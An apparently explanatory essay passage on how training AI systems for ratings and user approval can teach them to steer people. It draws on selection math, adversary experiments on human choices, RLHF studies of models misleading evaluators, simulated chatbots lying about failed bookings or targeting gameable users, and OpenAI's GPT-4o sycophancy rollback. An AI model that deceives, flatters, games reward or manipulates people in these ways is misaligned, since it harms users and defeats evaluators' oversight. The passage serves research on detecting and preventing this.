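$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid R=r] = \frac{1}{1+s^2}\,r, \qquad \mathbb{E}[B \mid R=r] = \frac{s^2}{1+s^2}\,r$$

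The quality and bias shares of each rating point sum to one. Gao and colleagues use the same split to describe random errors in a reward model.

The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.77. The winning rating therefore averages $1.77\sqrt{1+s^2}$, and multiplying it by each share gives the winner's expected quality and bias effect.

| $s$ | Share from quality | Share from bias | Winner's quality | Winner's bias effect |
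|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% | 1.58 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 20% | 80% | 0.79 | 3.16 |

An unbiased rater would pick an answer with an average quality of 1.77. The weak bias lowers that by about a tenth, and the strong one by more than half. Even with the strong bias, the winner is better on average than an answer picked at random, which has an average quality of zero. Under the strong bias, choosing among 1,000 answers instead of 16 raises the winner's quality from 0.79 to 1.45 and its bias effect from 3.16 to 5.80. A company that tracked only quality would see steady improvement while its chatbot relied more and more on the bias.

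Correlation between quality and bias changes these results. With correlation $\rho$, the share from quality becomes

$$\frac{1+\rho s}{1+s^2+2\rho s}$$

If thorough answers also tend to look impressive, so that $\rho$ is 0.5, the winner's quality under the strong bias rises from 0.79 to 1.33. If the most appealing answers tend to be bad ones, with $\rho$ at −0.75, the winner's quality falls to −0.62, which is worse than picking at random. In this model, selection can lower quality only if $s$ is greater than 1 and $\rho$ is below $-1/s$. With the weak bias and the same correlation of −0.75, selection works against the bias because the answers that appeal most to it are so poor that raters pass them over, and the winner's bias effect is −0.31.

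Selecting the highest-rated answers can still fail when rating errors are uncorrelated with quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which ratings are right on average at every level of quality, but mediocre answers get ratings with large random errors while very good and very bad answers are rated accurately. The highest ratings then go almost entirely to mediocre answers that were overrated by chance.

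Dependence of this kind may also explain the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues observed, which independent normal errors can't produce. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows that the starting model also matters, using a small set of possible outputs with an average true reward of 0.31. When the flawed score overrates bad outputs that are rare at first, selection raises the true reward to about 0.68, then lowers it toward 0.10. When the score overrates a bad output that is already common, the true reward falls from the start.

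### Knowing people's weaknesses or their values

The calculation treats selection as blind, but a recommender learns about each user as it goes. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a system that picks one video a day from 1,000 and tries to get the user to watch it to the end. Each video has five features related to preferences, such as genre and storyline, and five related to irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. Each user has five matching tastes and five matching weaknesses. The probability of finishing a video is

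$$e^{-\Delta_R^2-\Delta_p^2}$$

where $\Delta_R$ is the distance between the video and the user's tastes, and $\Delta_p$ is the distance between the video and the user's weaknesses. Only a match with tastes benefits the user, who gains $10-100\Delta_R^2$ from watching, compared with zero for doing something else.

Gorman and Armstrong compared four systems that maximize completed videos. One starts out knowing nothing about the user, one knows the user's tastes, one knows the user's weaknesses, and one knows both. They also included a fifth system that always picks the video the user would most enjoy. Averaged over 150 users, the system that knew both tastes and weaknesses got about 77 percent of its videos watched to the end but left users worse off, with a reward of about −2.4. The system that picked the most enjoyable videos had a completion rate of about 46 percent and a reward of about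 +3.

The system given information only about users' tastes did the least harm of the four at first, but did more as it learned their weaknesses. The system given information only about weaknesses at first exploited them as much as it could, then did less harm as it learned users' tastes. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that giving an AI information about people's irrationalities is more dangerous than giving it information about their values, because a system with information only about values has to offer something of value to achieve its goal.

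The simulation supports this for the early period, but all four systems were heading toward the same behavior. Even the one that started with no knowledge learned to exploit weaknesses just from whether people finished their videos. The long-run difference between +3 and −2.4 came from the objective, so withholding knowledge of people's weaknesses would do little more than delay the exploitation. The negative sign also depends on an assumption about what else users could be doing. If each video were worth five points more relative to the alternative, the system that knew everything would leave users slightly better off, but still much less so than the system that served their tastes.

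### When optimization enlarges a bias already in the data

Shapira and colleagues give an exact condition for when training makes a bias worse. They study sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief. Suppose the starting model agrees with probability $p$ and corrects the user otherwise. Under the ideal solution described earlier, in which training multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, the probability of agreeing changes by

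$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the agreeing answers and $m_0$ is its average over the corrections. Sycophancy grows exactly when $m_1$ is larger. The factor $p(1-p)$ means that training has almost nothing to amplify if the starting model hardly ever agrees with the false belief.

More optimization can reduce a bias as well as enlarge it. Weak optimization favors the kind of answer with the higher average reward, while strong optimization favors the kind that includes the highest-scoring answers. Suppose the starting model agrees half the time and every agreeing answer scores 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth scores 5. Under weak optimization, with $\beta$ at 10, agreement rises slightly to 51 percent. Under stronger optimization, with $\beta$ at 1, it drops to 15 percent because the few high-scoring corrections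 dominate.

Shapira and colleagues then trace the rewards back to the raters. For each comparison between an agreeing answer and a correction, they convert the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer into log-odds. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits people's preferences exactly, agreeing answers get a higher average reward than corrections precisely when the average of these log-odds is positive.

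Gentle training can reduce sycophancy even when raters usually prefer agreement. Suppose 90 percent of agreeing answers beat a typical correction 60 percent of the time, and the other 10 percent are so bad that they win only 1 percent of the time. Agreement then wins 54 percent of comparisons, but its average log-odds of winning are slightly negative because the few lopsided losses outweigh the many narrow wins, so gentle training would make the model less sycophantic.

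Shapira and colleagues tested how often the condition holds in practice, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the chatbot's reply. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections, and scored them with public reward models trained on human comparisons. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. The researchers then had a separate chatbot generate several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on the prompts where agreement scored higher and less common on the others.

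The experiment is stronger evidence for the predicted direction of the bias than for its human origin. Shapira and colleagues produced the two sets of answers with different instructions, and they acknowledge that the reward models may have been responding to an encouraging style instead of to agreement itself. The reward models were also small, with at most 7 billion parameters, and may have been unable to identify some of the correct answers. The theory assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimization.

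### How large the incentive is

The four premises establish that when a bias leads people to respond better to some outputs than they would on considered judgment, training rewards a model for producing more of those outputs. The premises don't determine how strong this incentive is compared with the incentive to be useful. In the calculation with 16 answers, the result depended on $s$ and $\rho$, and the premises don't determine the value of either.

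A small bias can have a large effect. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a system that must wait a long time between chances to earn a large reward. If the reward function mistakenly gives it a twentieth as much for staying at an intermediate state, the best strategy is to stay there and never collect the large reward.

Estimating $s$ would require people to judge the same outputs twice, once as they normally would and once under the conditions for considered judgment. Even then, it would take experiments on a particular model to determine how far that model has responded to the incentive.

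## Experiments in which a model is trained to steer human choices

A laboratory is the easiest place to test whether training can find ways to move people, because the experimenter controls everything a person sees. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained models, which they call adversaries, to push people toward particular choices without giving the models any psychological theory. Because the adversaries were explicitly trained to steer people, these experiments are poor evidence about how often a feed trained only for clicks ends up doing so, but they are much better evidence about what a model can learn to do from records of human choices.

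### Training against a stand-in for people

Dezfouli and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the adversaries against a simulated person, because the training needed up to a million iterations, far more than volunteers could sit through.

They began with records of people doing a task under ordinary conditions and fitted a recurrent neural network to them. A recurrent network keeps an internal state, here a list of at most ten numbers. It updates the state on every trial, using the person's last action, the reward that followed and whatever is now on the screen. From the state it computes a probability for each action the person might take next. Training adjusts the network to make this loss as small as possible:

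$$L(\Theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t}\log \pi_t^n(a_t^n)$$

Here $a_t^n$ is what person $n$ did on trial $t$, $\pi_t^n(a_t^n)$ is the probability the network gave to that action, and $\Theta$ is the set of network parameters. The loss is small when the network gave high probabilities to what people did. Dezfouli and colleagues call the fitted network the learner model.

The researchers then froze the learner model and trained the adversary against it. In the simplest case, the adversary receives the learner model's internal state, selects which actions to reward on the next trial, and scores a point each time the learner model takes the target action. An early reward can affect choices much later, so training maximizes the adversary's total score over the whole task.

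Finally, the adversary controlled the task for new people. The learner model now tracked each person's actual choices instead of making its own. Each choice updated the model's internal state, which the adversary used as input.

The method can fail if the adversary creates situations unlike any in the original records, because the learner model may predict poorly there and the adversary may rely on a quirk of the network that no person shares. Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks small to reduce this risk, but only the tests on people could show whether the adversaries worked.

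### Two squares with equal rewards

In the first task, a bandit task, a person chooses 100 times between a square on the left and a square on the right. After each choice, a smiling face means a reward of one cent and a sad face means no reward. Before each choice, the adversary assigns a reward to the left square, the right square, both or neither. It must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the 100 trials, so it can't simply reward people for choosing the target square. People see only the result for the square they chose.

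Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the learner model to the choices of 484 people from an earlier study and tested the adversary on 157 new people recruited online. These new people chose the target square 70 percent of the time. The learner model had chosen it 76.4 percent of the time in simulation, so the adversary was less effective on real people, perhaps because the two groups of people came from different populations.

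The comparison was with an even split rather than a control group. *Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the earlier data and found no significant preference for either option among those 484 people, so an even split is a reasonable baseline.

A simulated game between the adversary and the learner model shows how the steering works. The adversary first assigns rewards to the target on several trials in a row. Once the learner model is very likely to choose the target, the adversary assigns rewards to the other square, where the learner model probably won't see them. Dezfouli and colleagues call this "burning" the rewards. During this phase the adversary rewards the target only occasionally, which saves rewards for later and hardly weakens the preference. If the learner model chooses the other square, the adversary rewards the target more often for a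 while.

In another simulated game, the learner model tended to alternate. After it tried the non-target square and found nothing, it usually went back to the target on the next trial, and the adversary placed non-target rewards on those trials. Nobody had programmed any of these tactics into the adversary or built in the information that some people alternate.

### Lapses of attention and a game of trust

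In the second task, people saw 350 shapes one at a time. They had to press the space bar for one shape, such as an orange circle, and not press it for another, such as a blue triangle. Nine in ten shapes required a press. The adversary controlled only the order of the shapes and received no information about people's responses.

People made an average of 11.7 errors in 350 trials when the adversary set the order and 9.5 when the order was random. Dezfouli and colleagues excluded anyone who made 32 or more errors in either condition, which may have hidden part of the effect if the adversary caused anyone to make that many.

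As the task went on in the random condition, people more often failed to hold back. The adversary therefore moved more of the rare shapes toward the end. It kept some spread across the task, because grouping them all at the end would probably have backfired by requiring people to stay alert only briefly.

The third task is a ten-round game for two players. In each round, an investor receives 20 units and sends any part of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee returns some share of the tripled amount. People played the investor, and the adversary played the trustee, choosing to return 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent.

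Dezfouli and colleagues trained two adversaries against the same learner model. The profit-seeking adversary maximized its own earnings over the ten rounds. The fairness-seeking adversary minimized the gap between the two players' final totals.

The profit-seeking adversary played against 209 people, making high repayments at first and then cutting them sharply. Early in the game, it returned up to 75 percent to investors who had sent very little, which encouraged them to send more. It returned nothing in the last round, when there were no future investments to encourage. It earned significantly more than a trustee that made random repayments. Zhang and colleagues put its average earnings from people at 273 units, compared with the 600 it would have received from someone who sent everything in every round and got nothing back.

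The fairness-seeking adversary, which played 155 people, also benefited from building trust. If an investor sends $x$ units, the round ends evenly only if the trustee returns $2x-10$, so an investment of 10 units requires returning 10 of the 30 received. If the investment is below 5, the investor stays ahead even if the trustee returns nothing. The adversary therefore made large repayments early on, even to small investors, and later brought repayments into line with investments. The final gap between investor and trustee earnings was smaller than with either the random trustee or the profit-seeking one.

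Both adversaries used the same learned knowledge of how people respond to repayments, and only their objectives differed. Gorman and Armstrong's simulations of video recommenders had also suggested that, in the long run, what a system maximized mattered more than what it initially knew about people. Unlike those simulations, the trust game involved real people.

### Psychological theory against learned models

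Dezfouli and colleagues also ran the bandit task with a simple algorithm, Q-learning, in place of people. Q-learning keeps an estimate $Q$ of what each option pays. After choosing an option, it moves that option's estimate toward the result:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q)$$

Here $r$ is 1 for a reward and 0 for none, and $\alpha$ sets how fast the estimate changes. The algorithm usually picks the option with the higher estimate. A new adversary, trained against a network fitted to Q-learning's choices, got the algorithm to choose the target 73.4 percent of the time.

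The adversary for Q-learning used different tactics from the one for people. A few target rewards in the first half were enough to keep the probability of choosing the target at around 70 to 80 percent, as long as the other option gave no reward. Toward the end, the adversary used up the non-target rewards and rewarded the target more often to cancel their effect. Dezfouli and colleagues then swapped the two adversaries in simulation.

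| Who made the choices | Adversary trained for | Target chosen |
|---|---|---|
| People | People | 70% |
| Learner model of people | People | 76.4% |
| Learner model of people | Q-learning | 58.1% |
| Q-learning | Q-learning | 73.4% |
| Learner model of Q-learning | Q-learning | 73.8% |
| Learner model of Q-learning | People | 55.2% |

Each adversary lost most of its effect against the opponent it wasn't built for. The human choice data evidently contain regularities that Q-learning lacks, and such failures to transfer can help show how much a theory leaves out. But no real person played against the adversary built for Q-learning, so the 58.1 percent figure is only as reliable as the learner model.

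The bandit task came from a contest announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019), which invited researchers to steer people under the same rules, with 100 choices and 25 rewards for each option. Entrants in the static track fixed the whole reward schedule in advance, while those in the dynamic track submitted a program that could react to each choice. The contest was meant to compare mathematical models of choice with psychological rules of thumb.

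In simulations, reward schedules steered choices more effectively when they were optimized for the correct model of the learner. A fixed schedule optimized for Q-learning led a simulated Q-learner to choose the target 64 percent of the time. A schedule optimized for a different psychological model, CATIE, achieved 53 percent, which was worse than the 55 percent achieved by a rule of thumb that placed the target's rewards at the start and the other option's at the end. When schedules reacted to each choice, optimizing for Q-learning achieved 70 percent and optimizing for CATIE achieved 52 percent.

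CATIE stands for Contingent Average, Trend, Inertia, and Exploration, the tendencies it combines to predict a choice. More than 3,000 people took part in the contest. *Beyond intuition*, AlphaGalileo's press release for the results Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein published in 2025, reports that the most effective schedule was based on CATIE, ahead of schedules based on Q-learning and on intuition.

That result probably applies only to the static track. In *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) report that their dynamic entry, RaCaS, beat every other algorithm in either track. The 262 people who played against it chose the target 69.8 percent of the time, about five percentage points more than with the best static schedule.

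RaCaS came from a hunch that people like to feel they have worked out a pattern. It first rewards every second choice of the target, then every third, fourth and fifth, before shortening the interval again. If a person tries the other option, the pattern pauses until they commit to the target again. RaCaS assigns the other option's rewards mostly when the person seems sure to choose the target, and leaves any remaining ones for the final trials.

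Intuition also did well in the static track. Springer Nature Communities' *Behind RaCaS* reports that its creators' best fixed schedule, which they built from rules of thumb, reached about 64 percent and did not differ significantly from the winner. The contest is therefore clearer evidence for CATIE over Q-learning than for mathematics over intuition.

The RaCaS result doesn't settle whether a theory steers people better than a network fitted to human choices. The adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues trained reached 70 percent under the same rules, practically the same result as RaCaS, although the two were tested on different people in separate studies. Training the adversary required records from 484 people, whereas RaCaS

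came from a good idea by two doctoral students in computational neuroscience. *Learning to Lie* (2025) applies a learned model to teams in which people make decisions with a malicious AI and allocate influence according to how far they trust each other's answers. The model, fitted to records of such teamwork, accurately predicted how influence shifted, but predicting people well doesn't guarantee steering them better than a theory would.

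### Biased people or selected evidence

Choosing one square 70 percent of the time when both had equal rewards was not necessarily a mistake, because people in these experiments never saw equal rewards. With RaCaS, about three quarters of the rewards people found came from the target, which is more than its share of their choices, so in their experience choosing the target was rewarded more often. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which people tried the other square less and less, which let the algorithm hide more of that square's rewards.

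Q-learning gets caught in the same loop. Suppose both of its estimates start at 0.5 and the learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.2. After three unrewarded tries of the non-target option, that option's estimate falls to 0.26. It stays there until Q-learning tries the option again, however many rewards the adversary assigns to it in the meantime. Pattern-seeking and boredom play no part in Q-learning, yet its adversary steered it slightly further than the other adversary steered people. Anyone who learns only from the results of their own choices is vulnerable to this, even if their reasoning is sensible.

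Zhang and colleagues used the same method to steer four language models, all already dated by 2026. The adversary raised the share of target choices from 30 to 68 percent for GPT-3.5, from 38 to 94 percent for Gemini-1.5, from 57 to 93 percent for GPT-4 and from 62 to 95 percent for DeepSeek-V3. The last three tended to settle on whichever option first gave a reward and rarely switched.

A model that was easy to steer in one task was not necessarily easy to steer in another. GPT-3.5 was the hardest to steer in the bandit task because it kept trying the other option, but it lost the most in the trust game, where the profit-seeking adversary earned 377 units from it. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 invested so cautiously that they earned more than their adversaries. A high rate of target choices therefore shows that an adversary has found a predictable pattern of behavior, which may or may not be a bias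 that people have.

Evidence also suggests that selective information isn't the whole explanation, because people can draw wrong conclusions from fair evidence. *On the role of exploitation and exploration strategies* describes an experiment in which people encountered one option more often than another, although both had the same winning rate. They judged the more frequent option's winning rate to be roughly 7.5 percent higher. When wins were common, they kept choosing that option, and they kept the belief despite several chances to correct it.

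The steering also seems to have cost people money. Among those who played against RaCaS, people who chose the target 40 to 60 percent of the time found 28 rewards on average, while the others found 24.6. The difference is only about three cents, and people who explore more may also differ in other ways. But people who wanted as many rewards as possible would presumably have tried the other square more if they had known what the algorithm was doing. Their choices therefore fell short of their considered judgment, even if each step of their learning was reasonable.

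RaCaS combines an attractive pattern with hidden rewards, so its success doesn't show which of the two influenced people's choices. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether people wanted predictability, a sense of control or something else. An experiment could separate the causes by hiding the same rewards but rewarding the target at irregular intervals. Another could show half the participants what reward the unchosen square would have given. If the preference for the target disappeared in that group, the hidden rewards would be the likely explanation, and any remaining preference would have to have another cause. Dan and Loewenstein mention full feedback of this kind as a possible extension of their contest.

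In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues propose a way to detect such steering from records of behavior. They fit recurrent networks with only four internal units to choices in the bandit and go/no-go tasks, then look for fixed points, the preferences a network settles into if the same event keeps happening. In the bandit task, the fixed point for unrewarded choices moved from −0.24 under ordinary conditions to +1.11 under an adversary. If these values are log-odds of choosing an option, they correspond to probabilities of about 44 and 75 percent.

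They also found that a person's fixed point before steering predicted their susceptibility to it, with a correlation of −0.60. The 36 percent who resisted had been nearly indifferent between the options at the start. Their proposed audit would flag users whose fixed points drift outside the normal range. Such drift could indicate that something unusual is shaping people's choices, but a legitimate change in the options' rewards might also cause it, so an auditor would still need to examine the rewards.

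### Altered images and explanations

Experiments with images avoid the problem of hidden rewards, because people see everything they are judging. Small changes to a photograph's pixels can make an image classifier mistake a cat for a dog, even though a person still sees a cat. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether such changes affect people at all. They gave each of ten classifiers an added layer that blurs images roughly as the eye does, then computed changes that fooled all ten at once. Then 38 people saw the images for about a fifteenth of a second each and had to choose between two labels, such as cat and dog.

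Altering an image might cause errors just by making it less clear, so as a control the researchers flipped the pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the photograph. The flipped pattern degrades the image about as much but no longer fools classifiers. They also altered pictures of other things, for example changing an airplane to look more like a dog to a classifier, and made people choose between cat and dog. Neither answer was right, so this tested whether the alteration affected which wrong answer people gave. The changes influenced people's classifications. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with brief viewing in which error rates were 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with the flipped pattern.

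Veerabadran and colleagues, most of them at Google or Google DeepMind, then removed the time limit, leaving the images on the screen until the person chose. They showed people two altered versions of the same photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, even if the photograph showed something else. No pixel changed by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, and in some pairs the limit was 2. In three experiments with almost 400 people each, people's choices matched the classifiers' about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance.

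This effect is much smaller than the one in the bandit task, but hidden evidence and lack of time can't explain it. The classifiers were trained on labeled photographs, not on records of how people react to altered ones. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and classifiers probably respond to some of the same statistical patterns in natural images. Elsayed and colleagues had observed that known cognitive biases and optical illusions generally don't resemble small changes to photographs. So in at least one case, a model found an influence on human judgment that no existing account of bias would have suggested.

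Researchers still dispute how far people and classifiers agree. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* examined earlier experiments that used more obviously strange images, and tested whether the agreement depended on which answers people could choose from. In one case, a classifier had labeled an image with a fluorescent orange curve as a volcano. People may pick "volcano" from a list because nothing else on it is orange and curved, so the researchers offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as alternatives. Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that agreement in such experiments is weak and depends on the images and the design. The criticism applies less to their own experiment, which compares two versions of one photograph, because both versions share the same obvious features.

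Many AI systems that recommend decisions explain their advice to help people judge when to trust it, but these explanations can also be used to steer people. In 2024, researchers fitted a model of how people combine a recommendation with its explanation, then used it to alter explanations so that people would move toward a chosen decision. This worked in several tasks, for both harmful and benign purposes, and people often noticed nothing wrong with the explanations.

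An altered explanation can steer people without exploiting any flaw in their reasoning. If it misstates why the system recommended a loan or a diagnosis, even a careful reader will go wrong, like the partner in Susser and colleagues' example who cleaned the house for a visit that was never going to happen. To find out how much of the effect comes from bias, an experimenter could have the model choose which explanation to show from a set of accurate ones, then check whether people stand by their decisions after seeing the rest.

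## Language models trained on ratings and user approval

Dezfouli and colleagues rewarded their adversaries for steering people. Companies that train chatbots on human ratings want good answers, so any steering would be a side effect. Researchers have looked for it in laboratory training runs, in an update to ChatGPT that went wrong and in released models. Whether such steering exploits a cognitive bias depends on why people approve a bad answer. Sometimes they lack a fact they need to judge it, and learning that fact would change their verdict. If they have the facts and still misjudge the answer, a cognitive bias is the better explanation.

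### Convincing hurried evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether standard RLHF teaches a model to be right or only to look right. In a reading task, a language model chose between two possible answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In a programming task, it wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem (34 on average).

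For the reading task, the researchers tried one reward model trained on human judgments of similar answers and arguments, and another trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from two chatbots. They had no large collection of human ratings for programs, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark. They based this choice on a pilot study in which evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

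People then judged answers from before and after the training without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. The judges earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF | Rise in percentage points |
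|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

These rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Over all questions, approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, while correctness hardly improved. The evaluators tried at least as hard with the later model. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for correctness, approval of wrong answers rose much less, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

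After RLHF, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and defended one answer throughout, whereas the earlier version sometimes switched to defending the other partway through. The programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to check by reading. One of its programs passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's tests. The earlier version's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent, but its error was easy to see because the code was clearly laid out.

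Much of this could happen without any bias. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which most adults would need around a quarter of an hour to read, so readers could not get through most of the evidence in three minutes. A programmer whose tests all pass has a sensible, though weak, reason to approve the code. But lack of time should only leave people guessing, with an error rate of about 50 percent. With the task-specific reward model, the readers' error rate rose from 42.9 to 58.5 percent, so the arguments seem to have misled them. Repeating the test without a time limit would help show why. If readers could look up every quotation and still approved the wrong answers, their errors would look more like a bias.

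Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading answers with a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity as input. Their probe did little better than guessing, although a similar one had detected deliberately planted sabotage in another model almost perfectly.

### Stories cut too short

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) cast doubt on the reading experiment. Chandna and colleagues had planned to build on the study, but when they reran it, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

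The training code cut each story off after roughly 480 tokens. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, it judged that about 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to settle the questions. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without the story. The model in training therefore usually lacked the information to find the right answer, and the reward model lacked the information to recognize it. Almost the only way to earn a higher reward was to write more persuasive arguments.

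The researchers then corrected the experiment that used the Chatbot Arena reward model. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. In the original setup, it had fallen from about 52 percent to about 50.

Chandna and colleagues' control experiment doesn't support their claim that the missing stories alone caused the earlier reward hacking, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell. When they put the missing-story faults back but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance and the reward hacking did not return. Access to the stories explains the gain in accuracy, but the newer model or the added reasoning may have ended the reward hacking.

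The re-examination is also narrower than its headline result suggests, because it repaired only one of the three experiments and involved no human evaluators. The model reached 72 percent accuracy after the repaired training, but nobody has measured whether that training made its remaining wrong answers more convincing, which is what the original study was about. The programming experiment had milder faults. Its code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

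The original team replied that both features were realistic. They said that reinforcement learning software commonly shortens long inputs, and that they withheld the story from the reward model because raters with little time can't check a long article either. They still regard the resulting deception as unintended. But Chandna and colleagues point out that the original paper had not mentioned these choices.

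The reply is reasonable for the reward model, since hurried raters do reward arguments they can't check. It is weaker for the model that had to answer, because a rater's lack of time doesn't stop a chatbot from reading the document. The reading experiment still supports a more limited finding, that training improves persuasion when the reward can't track correctness. The main cause was missing information, so the experiment offers little evidence about bias.

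### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Chandna and colleagues did not dispute that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, but they distinguished between paid raters' feedback and users' feedback. A chatbot usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge it, so a misleading tactic has to work on raters in general. Users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, and companies can collect their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks for free.

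Carroll had already helped lead a study of that situation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot with safety training, and had other language models play its users. They trained the chatbot on these users' feedback over several rounds, in four settings:

- In therapy-like conversations, users wanted support for something harmful, such as drug use or violence. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
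- Users asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool failed where they couldn't see it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.
- Users were undecided about trying something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the bad consequences.
- Users asked political questions that gave away their own opinions. The chatbot learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views.

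The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training, although the chatbot had rarely behaved this way before. Similar training had similar effects on Google's Gemma 2 models, which had up to 27 billion parameters.

In the booking case, the user lacks information. Anyone would thank an assistant they believed had made their booking, and would stop if they saw the error message. The therapy conversations come closer to exploiting a bias, because the user knows what the chatbot is encouraging and approves anyway.

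Most people seeking help would probably not reward such encouragement, so Williams and colleagues also ran the therapy conversations with a mixed population in which only some users were "gameable", meaning that harmful tactics could win their approval. Even when only 2 percent were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users while giving the others appropriate advice. Treating the groups differently earned the most approval, because the other users would have given worse feedback if they had received the same encouragement. The chatbot could use background details in the conversation to distinguish the groups, and the result held even when those details did not describe the gameable users as gullible.

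This kind of targeting is hard to detect. Suppose 2 percent of a chatbot's users were gameable, and it behaved badly with all of them and nobody else. A random sample of 500 users would include about ten bad conversations, and a standard test might find none if its questions lacked the cues that mark a user as gameable. When Williams and colleagues gave their trained models standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the scores were often close to the original chatbot's, even when every user in training had been gameable. When only 2 percent had been, the scores were no different from the original's.

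Attempts to prevent the behavior had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy conversations, even when the examples made up 75 percent of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training stopped the booking assistant from lying about its bookings, but the assistant learned to discourage people from traveling instead, for example by mentioning the weather.

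Experiments with simulated users can show how training responds to a weakness in the feedback, but not how common that weakness is in real people. In these runs, the chatbot quickly learned to exploit the weakness, even when only a small minority of simulated users had it and even though the chatbot started out well behaved. Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected harmful behavior and wrote the instructions that made some simulated users reward it. They call unrealistic their assumption that undecided users who go on to do something harmful have a good experience and then rate the chatbot more highly. No real people gave feedback in any of the training, so the experiments leave open whether people would respond in the same way.

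An equivalent experiment on real people would be expensive, and hard to justify in conversations about drug use. Williams and colleagues argued that the human evaluations by Wen and colleagues made their own results more credible. The re-examination that Carroll later advised has weakened that support.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. Real users' approval played a part in this. In its short first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

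OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on May 2, 2025. The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the thumbs data had probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favor agreeable responses.

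OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it relied on for releases measured sycophancy. Users in small trials seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well.

This is the best evidence so far that training on approval can cause unintended problems in a real product, but it is weaker evidence about how that happens. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and did not publish a comparison of the same update with and without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The trials were favorable, as one would expect if the chatbot exploited a weakness for praise, but a real improvement would also have produced favorable results.

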